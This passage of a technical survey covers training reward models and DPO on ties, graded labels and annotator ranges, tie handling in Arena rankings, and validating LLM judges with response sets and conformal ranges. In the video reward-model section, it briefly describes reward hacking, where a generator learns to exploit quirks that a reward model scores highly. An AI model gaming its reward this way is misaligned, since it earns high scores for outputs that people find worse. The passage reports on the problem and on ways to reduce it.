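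Having annotators rate the same items again would also test their ranges. If a range contains every position an annotator would accept, their point rating should change more often, and by more, on items where they marked a wide range. If their ratings are just as stable on those items as on items with narrow ranges, the width may reflect a habit of marking wide ranges more than doubt about the item.

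## Training models on ties, graded answers and disagreement

Developers often discard ties and grades that annotators recorded. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta's annotators graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama team merged the top two grades and discarded every pair with a lower grade. Qwen2's developers (2024) avoided close pairs from the start. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, they used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then used only the best and the worst for DPO training. Both models are two years old, so current practice may differ.

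Dropping ties loses more data when the responses are more similar. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. Dropping ties also removes the clearest examples of responses that should get similar scores.

### How a tie changes the loss

Let $d$ be the gap between the scores of two responses. The ordinary loss for a win, $-\log\sigma(d)$, always falls as $d$ grows, so training keeps widening the gap. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced it in DPO with losses based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. The Rao-Kupper losses, leaving out a constant, are

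$$\text{win: } -\log\sigma(d-\alpha) \qquad\qquad \text{tie: } -\log\sigma(d-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

In the tie loss, the term $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$ falls as the gap $d$ increases and the term $-\log\sigma(-d-\alpha)$ falls as $d$ decreases, so their sum is smallest when $d = 0$.

A simpler method keeps the ordinary loss but gives the tie a soft label of 0.5, which counts it as half a win for each response. The table shows how strongly each method widens (positive numbers) or narrows (negative numbers) the gap of a tied pair. As before, $\nu$ is 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson.

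| How training treats the tie | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a win for the higher-scoring response | +0.50 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Rao-Kupper tie | 0 | −0.67 | −0.94 |
| Davidson tie | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

Ties should also keep the model near its reference copy. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of people prefer A to B. Ideally, DPO multiplies the reference copy's odds of producing A instead of B by

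$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a tie, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the factor is 1, so the ideal model keeps the odds it started with. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million.

### Experiments with constructed ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they used a model to produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tie. For summarisation, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO. For each text, they then treated the pair of summaries with the smallest gap under this model as a tie.

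Ordinary DPO did worse when the ties were added to its training data with the slightly better response labelled as the winner. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO did about as well with ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The researchers also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties among new translation pairs. These are the results for $\beta = 0.1$. A pair counts as a tie if the Rao-Kupper model gives a tie the highest probability.

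| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO with ties as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

DPO without ties tended to give tied pairs a large gap in one direction or the other. Raising the threshold for a tie wouldn't have helped much, because its gaps varied about as much for ties as for clear pairs.

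However, no person called any of these pairs a tie. Two translations with nearly the same metric score are probably similar in quality, but human ties can have other causes, such as an annotator who can't judge. In those cases, it may be wrong to train the model toward a gap of zero. The experiments also didn't test soft labels of 0.5, so they don't show that DPO needs a special tie model.

*RENEW* (2026) tested soft labels on models that learn to predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. A simulated judge called a tie when two predictions had the same error. Labelling ties 0.5 instead of dropping them had small and inconsistent effects. In the puzzle game Sokoban, it reduced the error of a basic method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. With five runs of each, neither change was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

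Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 human comparisons without a tie option. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, at most about 2% of the pairs. People call ties far more often on Chatbot Arena. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different shares of these ties. AI judges preferred the Rao-Kupper version of DPO to ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties grew. Its advantage was clearest when every pair was a tie, but ordinary DPO then had only nearly random preference labels to learn from.

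For datasets without ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose correcting the gaps between responses during training, because forced choices shrink them. With a very small model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 53.3% to 60.4%. But it changes the size of a gap, not which response is ahead, so it shouldn't affect accuracy once a model has learned the preferences. The uncorrected model was barely better than chance, and the correction may have helped it learn faster.

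### Reward models trained on human ties

Better evidence comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, who trained reward models on ties that people had called. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion and how well they matched the prompt. For each quality, they could choose either video or a tie. The researchers used the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 5$, which means that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. (The win formula printed in the paper attaches $\nu$ to the wrong video's strength, so anyone reusing the method should take the formula from the Rao-Kupper model itself.)

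The table compares this reward model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a separate set of human comparisons. When ties counted, the researchers chose for each model the threshold that gave it the best accuracy.

| Quality | With ties (Bradley-Terry / Rao-Kupper) | Without ties (Bradley-Terry / Rao-Kupper) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% / 60.5% | 77.1% / 76.3% |
| Motion | 59.4% / 64.6% | 73.5% / 72.4% |
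| Match with prompt | 53.1% / 53.6% | 71.6% / 72.1% |
| Overall | 61.2% / 61.5% | 72.6% / 73.4% |

Training on ties made the reward model much better at recognising ties in visual quality and motion, but hardly changed how well it picked winners. Random scores reached 59.1% accuracy for motion when ties counted, because a high enough threshold turns every pair into a tie. The Bradley-Terry model reached 59.4%, which suggests it had learned almost nothing about which videos people would call equal. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

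The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on those ratings picked the overall winner 70.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. The test answers were also comparisons, which may have favoured the Bradley-Terry model.

Recognising ties could matter when developers use the reward model to train a generator, because the generator can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *SoliReward* (2025), which describes another video reward model, adds ties to reduce this problem, known as reward hacking. A reward model trained only on wins and losses may give very high scores to videos with some quirk, which the generator then learns to produce. Ties between videos with and without the quirk would discourage such scores. They don't remove the problem, though, and Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that their own reward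 model can still give high scores to videos that people find much worse.

A later paper, *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), describes training a video reward model at Tencent with the tie loss, although the equation for its full loss uses the ordinary logistic form. The model reached 72.2% with ties on the same overall test, 11 points above the final model of Liu, Liu and colleagues. But the two models had different training data and base models, and the paper doesn't compare training with and without ties, so it doesn't show how much the tie loss contributed.

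In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the ties come from a language model that compares its own moral arguments in a tournament. The researchers fit Rao-Kupper scores to the results and use them as rewards for further training. They also pull the scores towards a neutral value, because an argument that won every comparison would otherwise have no finite score.

### Grades as soft labels

Soft labels can also preserve grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues give each answer a target $z$, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and train the reward model with

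$$-z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = z$, so a tie pulls the gap $d$ towards 0, "slightly better" pulls it towards 1.10, and "better" keeps widening it. The same loss works for DPO.

To justify these numbers, the researchers assume that the average label equals the share of the population who prefer the response. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. Annotators could produce an average label of 0.8 in these ways:

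| Answers offered | How annotators respond | Variance of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Better, worse | 80% better, 20% worse | 0.16 |
| Better, tie, worse | 60% better, 40% tie | 0.06 |
| Same, plus "slightly" better or worse | 20% better, 80% slightly better | 0.01 |

A team would need about 2.7 times as many labels with two answer options as with three to estimate the 80% equally precisely. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels also leave a reward model less random noise to fit, as long as the average stays the same.

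The figures for three and five answers are best cases. If 70% of annotators chose "better", 20% a tie and 10% "worse", the average would still be 0.8 but the variance would be 0.11. If the 80% and the 20% were all certain of their preference, nobody would choose the tie, so offering it would not reduce the variance. Finer answers therefore reduce noise when annotators are unsure, but not when they firmly disagree.

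### Does "slightly better" mean 75% of people?

If one response has a small spelling mistake, all annotators might call the other "slightly better". The average label would then be 0.75, even though they all prefer the correct version. With only two answer options, the average would be 1, so adding "slightly better" would change what the labels measure.

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the number a meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. An annotator who strongly prefers an answer that most people would dislike would have to call it worse. Annotators who ignore the instruction and grade by how strongly they prefer a response would still produce labels of 0.75, but those labels wouldn't be estimates of how many people prefer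 it.

A team could test the assumption by having one group of annotators choose between two responses and another group grade the same pairs. If "slightly better" works as intended, the average grade in favor of a response should match the share of the first group who chose it.

The published experiments don't test this assumption, because a reward model produced all the labels. For each pair, the researchers turned the model's score gap into a probability and drew labels that average to that probability, so the assumption was true by construction. They used 0.8 for "slightly better" in these experiments. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, whose prompts differ from the training data.

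| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point across label types.

Liu, Pan and colleagues then fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

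| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, prediction loss | Gemma, prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Adding ties to the training data had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy, but it made the predicted probabilities much more realistic. Without ties, both models were so overconfident that their loss was higher than 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% for every pair. Training only on ties fails because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

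Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model unnecessarily complicated for reward models. It needs a value for $\nu$ and would need more thresholds for five grades, while soft labels work with any number of grades. If grades measure strength, however, thresholds let an analyst estimate from the answers how large a gap people call "slight" instead of assuming it corresponds to 75%.

### Soft labels mix disagreement with ties

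If several annotators judge each pair, a team can use the share who prefer a response as its soft label, without asking anyone for a grade. But a 50–50 split and a unanimous tie both become 0.5. So when annotators compare the item with one at 5, the two camps in case P and the unsure annotators in case Q produce the same label, and the trained model gives both cases a gap of zero.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposes reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution should be wide when a response's value depends on something the data leave out, such as who is judging or what they care about. A long answer might score high with people who want detail and low with people who want a quick reply. In a synthetic test, the model gave wide distributions to the items whose value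 depended on such hidden information. The researchers suggest that developers examine these items by hand.

Often the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that response A beats B is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone can't determine these means and standard deviations. If A and B have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, A wins 76% of the time, and multiplying all four numbers by ten doesn't change that. This would matter little if the whole dataset shared one scale, but annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt could therefore have its own scale, so a wider distribution for one prompt than for another might not mean more disagreement.

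Fang and colleagues solve this with two fixed quality thresholds. A judge labels each response bad (below both), normal (between them) or good (above both). Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and a response has an 84% chance of passing 4 and a 50% chance of passing 7. If its quality follows a bell curve, the mean must be 7, since half the curve lies above 7. Because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, that point must be 4, so the standard deviation is 3.

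The researchers tested the method on datasets with several judgements per pair. The table gives accuracy for two of the datasets, first on RewardBench and then on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority answer | 75.9% / 57.1% | 77.7% / 60.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% / 59.3% | 79.4% / 60.9% |
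| Bell curve | 73.2% / 57.7% | 78.7% / 60.3% |
| Bell curve with thresholds | 80.4% / 58.2% | 83.8% / 61.4% |

The thresholds brought large gains on RewardBench but little gain on human preferences. After training on MultiPref, soft labels alone did better on human preferences. The quality labels in these rows came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model than the 3-billion-parameter one being trained. The gains may therefore come from learning to reproduce the stronger model's labels rather than from separating quality from disagreement. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same quality labels would have shown which explanation is right.

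Developers can use the distribution to avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike. To choose among several responses, Fang and colleagues ranked them by a low point of the distribution instead of its mean. Lower points led to choices that another reward model scored higher.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that a distribution for each response still doesn't record who holds which preference. Suppose two responses each please half the annotators. Their distributions look the same whether they please the same half or opposite halves. A team that wants to serve both groups has to keep track of each annotator's answers to tell these cases apart.

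### Reward models that output ratings

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show that raters are split into two groups. Curves that match the ranges in P and Q would look similar. Both would have a mean of 5, with standard deviations of about 3.1 for P and 2.3 for Q.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible reward model. It assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed scale, so it can have two peaks. The chance that the preferred response beats the rejected one is

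$$P = \sum_{k} p_{\text{preferred}}(k) \times P(\text{rejected response rates below } k)$$

Suppose the preferred response is equally likely to get a 2 or an 8, while the rejected one always gets a 5. The probability $P$ that the preferred response gets the higher rating is then one half. Training increases $P$ by shifting the preferred response's probability towards higher ratings and the rejected one's towards lower ratings.

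The model can represent two camps of annotators, but training on comparisons doesn't ensure that it learns them. If annotators split 50–50 between two responses, one response's scores might peak at 2 and 8 while the other's peak at 5, or both responses might have the same wide distribution of scores. The comparisons would differ only in how often the responses tie. Learning the right shape requires information about where annotators place each response on the scale.

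The paper labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad". Each label corresponds to a band of ratings, and training moves the response's probability into that band. With a strict limit, training would not push the model to improve further once its ratings were inside the band, so the researchers shape the loss to keep rewarding a larger difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

With this extra training, average accuracy across three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the size of the model. When RewardBench was included, the average fell slightly for three of the four sizes, but the researchers distrust that benchmark because some models may have seen its data. The bands were more useful for giving the scores a meaning than for identifying the better response.

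### Losses for ranges

A range is similar to a quality band, except that the annotator chooses its bounds. None of the studies in this section trained models on ranges given by people, so the losses below are untested designs.

The simplest loss penalises a prediction $r$ only if it falls outside the range $[l, u]$:

$$\max(0,\; l - r,\; r - u)^2$$

If an annotator gives a range of [2, 6], predictions of 3 and 5 both have zero loss, while a prediction of 8 has a loss of 4. Training on the midpoint would penalise both 3 and 5, although the annotator would accept either. But the range loss gives no further guidance once a prediction is inside everyone's range, so a team would probably have to combine it with comparisons.

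If the model outputs a bell curve, training can instead maximise the probability that falls inside the range:

$$-\log\left[\Phi\left(\frac{u-\mu}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{l-\mu}{s}\right)\right]$$

Fang and colleagues use the same formula for responses between their two thresholds. The formula suits ranges that contain one true value. A narrow curve inside a wide range has a loss near zero, so training does not push the model to reproduce the range's width. The curve's standard deviation would mainly reflect disagreement between annotators.

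To learn ambiguity as well, a model could predict the coverage curve, which gives the share of annotators who would accept each position. At each position $x$, the loss compares the model's prediction $a(x)$ with the actual share $c(x)$:

$$-c(x)\log a(x) - (1-c(x))\log(1-a(x))$$

Here is what each loss would ideally teach a model about P and Q:

| Loss | Case P | Case Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the range | A score of 5 | Any score from 1 to 9 |
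| Probability inside the range | Mean 5, standard deviation 2.9 | Any mean between 1 and 9, standard deviation near 0 |
| Coverage curve | Half accept 1 to 3, half accept 7 to 9, nobody accepts 5 | Everyone accepts 1 to 9 |

Only the coverage curve captures both cases fully, but it needs the most data. With four annotators, each person's range raises the curve by a quarter at every point it covers.

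A team that needs only comparisons could apply the overlap rule to each annotator's ranges and train on the resulting wins, losses and ties with the Rao-Kupper loss. The team could then use an existing reward model, but the single score for each response would again not show the difference between P and Q.

All these methods would also pass annotators' habits on to the model. An annotator who always marks wide ranges has little influence on a loss that penalises only predictions outside the range, and makes every item look ambiguous in a coverage curve. If that annotator judged most of the medical questions, the model would learn that medical answers are hard to rate.

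## Evaluating models with comparisons and ranges

People also use comparisons to rank finished models. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn users' votes into one score per model.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. The site shows new and leading models more often than others, so it reweights the votes to stop this from biasing the scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software that calculates the scores, gives each one a 95% confidence interval.

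Arena then ranks the models by score and reports a rank spread for each, which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have. The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

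This rule can tie models that are clearly different. In the example published with the software, which uses votes from 2025, the second-placed model's interval ran from 1,082 to 1,114 and the ninth-placed model's from 1,059 to 1,075. These intervals don't overlap, but the second-placed model could rank as low as sixth and the ninth-placed as high as fourth, so the current rule would tie them. Comparing two models' scores directly is therefore a better way to find out whether one beats the other.

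### What happens to tied votes

Ties in rank are separate from tied votes. Tang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena counted a tied vote as both a win and a loss, which is equivalent to half a win for each model. Their source is from 2023, and Arena's current policy doesn't specify how tied votes count.

Other groups use different methods. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, another public leaderboard, excludes ties from its win rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's voting data, gives the first model 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it lost or the user judged both responses bad.

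Suppose model A wins 36 of 100 votes, model B wins 24, and 40 are ties. Ten of the ties are "both bad" votes. On the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, A's lead depends heavily on how the analyst treats the ties:

| Treatment of the 40 ties | A's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 56% | 42 points |
| Dropped | 60% | 70 points |
| "Both bad" as 0 for A, other ties as half a win | 51% | 7 points |

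The last method makes sense for measuring how often A satisfied users, but not for a Bradley-Terry fit, because B would gain a win each time both models failed. If the data listed B first, A would lead by 78 points on the same votes.

Tang and colleagues tested whether it is better to count ties or ignore them, using about 160,000 votes from three datasets. They predicted each vote from the models' current scores, then updated the scores. Ignoring ties in the updates improved predictions under all four rating systems, even though the votes to be predicted still included ties. The average relative gains were 0.5% to 3.0%. For Bradley-Terry on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

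The result suggests that counting a tie as evidence of equal ability slightly distorts the scores. However, the researchers updated scores after every vote, whereas Arena fits a regression to all the votes at once, so ignoring ties might improve its leaderboard less.

### How many judgements a small difference needs

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses a standard formula to estimate how many votes an evaluation needs. Let $\delta$ be the margin by which a model's true win rate differs from 50%, leaving out ties. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

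$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes with a winner. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Votes with a winner | Total votes if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 110 |
| 60% | 263 | 438 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 1,753 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 10,958 |

An evaluation with 200 votes will therefore usually fail to detect a 55% win rate, and its finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence that two models are equal. Of 34 Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six had margins of ten percentage points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

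Small margins also occurred in 14% of image comparisons and in 41% of model pairs on a coding platform, where people could run the code before voting. These shares are rough because the analysis included comparisons with as few as ten votes, and the standard error of a win rate from ten votes is about 16 percentage points.

The paper recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In its example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full evaluation would need 731. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points, so the true win rate could be 63%, which would need only 156 votes, or 51%, which would need 26,300. A team would do better to decide in advance the smallest difference it cares about and use that in the formula.

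Choosing prompts more carefully may make differences between models easier to detect. The paper proves that if a model's advantage is spread evenly over many types of prompt, no method of allocating votes does much better than sampling each type in proportion. But a fixed set of prompts can reduce variation. For the same pairs of models, results varied about a third less between prompts on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set, than on Chatbot Arena. Differences were also easier to detect on MT-Bench with equal numbers of votes. The paper attributes this to larger margins, but its figures show a slightly smaller median margin on MT-Bench (28.5 points against 32.1), so the explanation is uncertain.

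### Do ties help to detect a difference?

The paper discards ties and argues that including them can't make a difference between models easier to detect. Rao and Kupper built their statistical model on the idea that ties carry information about the gap between two items. The two positions are compatible because ties can help show how close two models are without helping to detect which is better.

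In the example with 36 wins, 24 losses and 40 ties, only the wins and losses favour either model. The usual test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the number of votes with a winner:

$$\frac{36 - 24}{\sqrt{36 + 24}} = 1.55$$

This is below 1.96, so the result isn't significant. Without the 40 ties, or with 400 of them, the statistic would be the same.

Counting each tie as half a win doesn't change it either. The paper does report that half-wins increase the number of judgements needed, from 186 to 300 for pairs with small margins. But it assumes that votes vary as much as they would if each were a win or a loss. Half-wins reduce the variation as well as the margin, and with the correct variance, a team needs the same total number of votes whether it drops ties or halves them. (The two published counts are also inconsistent with the paper's formula, which gives 149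 and 239.)

Ties are much more useful for showing how close the models are. A's net lead, its wins minus its losses as a share of all votes, is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 27. An analyst who saw only the 60 votes with a winner would calculate a lead of 20 points, with an interval from −5 to 45. With the ties included, the analyst could rule out a net lead of 30 points over all votes. For a company deciding whether a cheaper model is good enough, knowing how close the models are may matter more than knowing which is slightly better.

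Ties hardly help to detect a small difference between two models. If a team knew how often equal models tie, fewer ties than expected would suggest that the models differ, though not which is better. But in the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$, ties fall only from 50% for equal models to 49.7% when one model wins 57% of the votes that aren't ties. A team would rarely know the expected rate that precisely, because easy prompts also produce more ties. The paper's advice to ignore ties is therefore sound for detecting small differences, but not for showing that two models are nearly equal.

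### Checking automated judges against people

Because human votes are expensive, many teams use a language model as the judge and check its answers against people's. This check can favour the wrong judge if people have to choose one answer when several seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where several answers seem reasonable. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, and they call the marked answers a response set.

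Suppose 40% of people consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it not toxic, and 30% think both answers are reasonable. If the last group must choose one answer, the share answering "toxic" could be from 40% to 70%. A judge with the same 40/30/30 split could give the opposite majority answer only because it resolves the doubtful cases differently. With response sets, where people select every answer they consider reasonable, "toxic" gets 70% and "not toxic" gets 60%, regardless of how people would have chosen between them.

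Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't reveal the response sets unless the task provides an answer for every case. A yes-or-no question needs a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. In comparisons, a clearly defined tie option serves the same purpose.

The two formats lead to different measures of agreement:

| People give | Measure | What it compares |
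|---|---|---|
| One answer | Hit rate | The most common human answer and the judge's |
| One answer | Kullback-Leibler divergence | The share of people and of judge runs choosing each answer |
| Every reasonable answer | Coverage | The answers that enough people accept and the judge's |
| Every reasonable answer | Mean squared error | The share of people and of judge runs accepting each answer |

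If people accept "toxic" 70% of the time and "not toxic" 60%, while the judge accepts them 80% and 50% of the time, the squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 tasks, including rating fluency, relevance and toxicity. They asked each model about every item ten times in each format. They then looked at how well the judge chosen by each measure performed in two practical uses, deciding what to filter out and estimating how common a property is.

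When the researchers used forced choices on the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral was the best judge for filtering, and Claude's consistency with people's filtering decisions was 30% worse. For fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. These models are old, but newer ones could also resolve doubtful cases differently from people.

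The study's main weakness is that nobody asked people for response sets. The researchers started with people's forced answers and assumed that some of those who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the judges, which for fluency ran from about 10% to 53%. The results therefore show how badly forced choices could mislead a team, but not how badly they usually do. Mean squared error also had an advantage, because the researchers defined good filtering using the same shares of accepted answers that it compares.

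Among the forced-choice measures, Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full distributions of human and judge answers worked best. It did nearly as well as the response-set measure until the assumed share reached 20–30%. A team with existing forced-choice answers might also be able to correct them with little extra annotation. In the simulations, 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set answers were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

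### Judges that output ranges

Automated judges can also provide a measure of uncertainty, because a language model assigns a probability to each score it could give. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average score, weighted by these probabilities, was consistently more useful than the single most likely score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned such probabilities into ranges by conformal prediction, which uses the judge's past errors to determine how wide a range must be.

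In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. The judge scores a calibration set of items that people have already rated.
2. For each item, the analyst calculates the distance between the judge's score and the human rating.
3. To get 90% coverage with 99 items, the analyst takes the 90th smallest distance.
4. The analyst adds and subtracts this distance from each new score. If the distance is 0.8, a score of 3.6 becomes the range [2.8, 4.4].

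At least 90% of such ranges should contain the human rating, provided the new items resemble the calibration items. This guarantee applies to the average across items, so coverage could be 100% for easy items and 80% for difficult ones.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine more flexible versions that can give uncertain items wider ranges. The table shows three of them with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each cell gives the ranges' average width on a 1-to-5 scale, then the share of human ratings they cover. The first two rows are for summaries and the last two for reasoning.

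| Task | CQR | R2CCP | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.15 / 94% | 0.69 / 91% | 0.67 / 89% |
| Coherence | 2.87 / 93% | 2.62 / 90% | 2.41 / 83% |
| DROP | 3.82 / 97% | 2.43 / 85% | 1.86 / 69% |
| GSM8K | 3.53 / 96% | 2.15 / 85% | 1.98 / 79% |

The ranges for consistency are narrow enough to be useful. Those for coherence span more than half the scale, and CQR's ranges for DROP span nearly all of it. On the reasoning tasks, the methods with narrower ranges fell well short of 90% coverage. The coverage guarantee should hold even with only about 100 calibration items per reasoning dataset, so the procedure probably didn't meet all of the guarantee's conditions.

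People usually rate in whole numbers, so Sheng and colleagues also adjusted the bounds. A range of [2.2, 3.9] contains only one possible rating, 3, so it can shrink to 3 without losing coverage. Expanding it to [2, 4] instead protects against small errors. The researchers also suggest using the midpoint of a range as the judge's score, since it seemed to match human ratings better than the original score. Showing the judge the range and asking it to score again didn't reliably help. *Robust Conformal Consensus*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach to several judges working together.

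Judging images was harder. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods with a judge that reads both images and text. The best-balanced method covered 90.0% of ratings with an average width of 3.05, about three quarters of the scale. Three others covered nearly 100% with ranges about 4.0 wide. After adjustment to whole numbers, the CQR methods gave every item the range [1, 5], which is uninformative because it covers every possible rating.

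A range can be wide even when the judge is accurate. If individual human ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9, even a judge that predicts the true average exactly needs a range about 3 points wide to cover 90% of them. A conformal range therefore combines the judge's errors with disagreement and inconsistency among people. Unlike an annotator's range, it doesn't show which scores any one person would accept.

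### Scoring a model against ranges

When people give ranges, the simplest way to test a judge is to count how often its score falls inside them. Another way is to spread each annotator's weight evenly over their range and measure the distance between the resulting distribution and the judge's. The table applies both methods to the two cases from the start, where annotators either split between [1, 3] and [7, 9] (P) or all mark [1, 9] (Q). Distances are Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 10.

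| Judge's output | Inside, P | Inside, Q | Distance, P | Distance, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 or 8, equally often | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Anything from 1 to 9, equally often | 25% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

In case Q, a judge that always answers 5 is perfect by the first method, which counts scores inside the range, but worst by the second, which measures distance. Counting is fairer if annotators would accept every position in their range, because the judge has then made no mistake. The distance is better when the judge is supposed to reproduce people's uncertainty or disagreement.

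If people gave only point ratings, a team can still check whether a judge's 90% ranges contain about 90% of those ratings. It should do this separately for narrow and wide ranges, and for low and high scores, because good results in one group can offset errors in another. If the judge outputs distributions, the team can run a similar check. For example, of the items the judge gives a 70% chance of being rated 4 or higher, about 70% should be.

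Coverage alone rewards wide ranges, so a score for the judge's ranges should also penalise width. The interval score, a standard rule, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the rating. When a 90% range misses, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the rating to the nearest bound. Lower scores are better. If the human rating is 4, the range [3, 4.5] scores 1.5, the wider range [1, 5] scores 4, and [2, 3], which misses the rating, scores 21.

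Wide human ranges create the opposite problem, because they can make even a poor judge look accurate. If all annotators mark [1, 9] on a scale from 0 to 10, 80% of scores chosen at random fall inside, and so does every score from a judge that always answers 5. A team can detect this by shuffling the judge's scores among the items and counting how many still fall inside. A judge that gives every item the same score does no better before shuffling than after. If 85% of a judge's scores fall inside before shuffling and 80% after, the judge has made only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.
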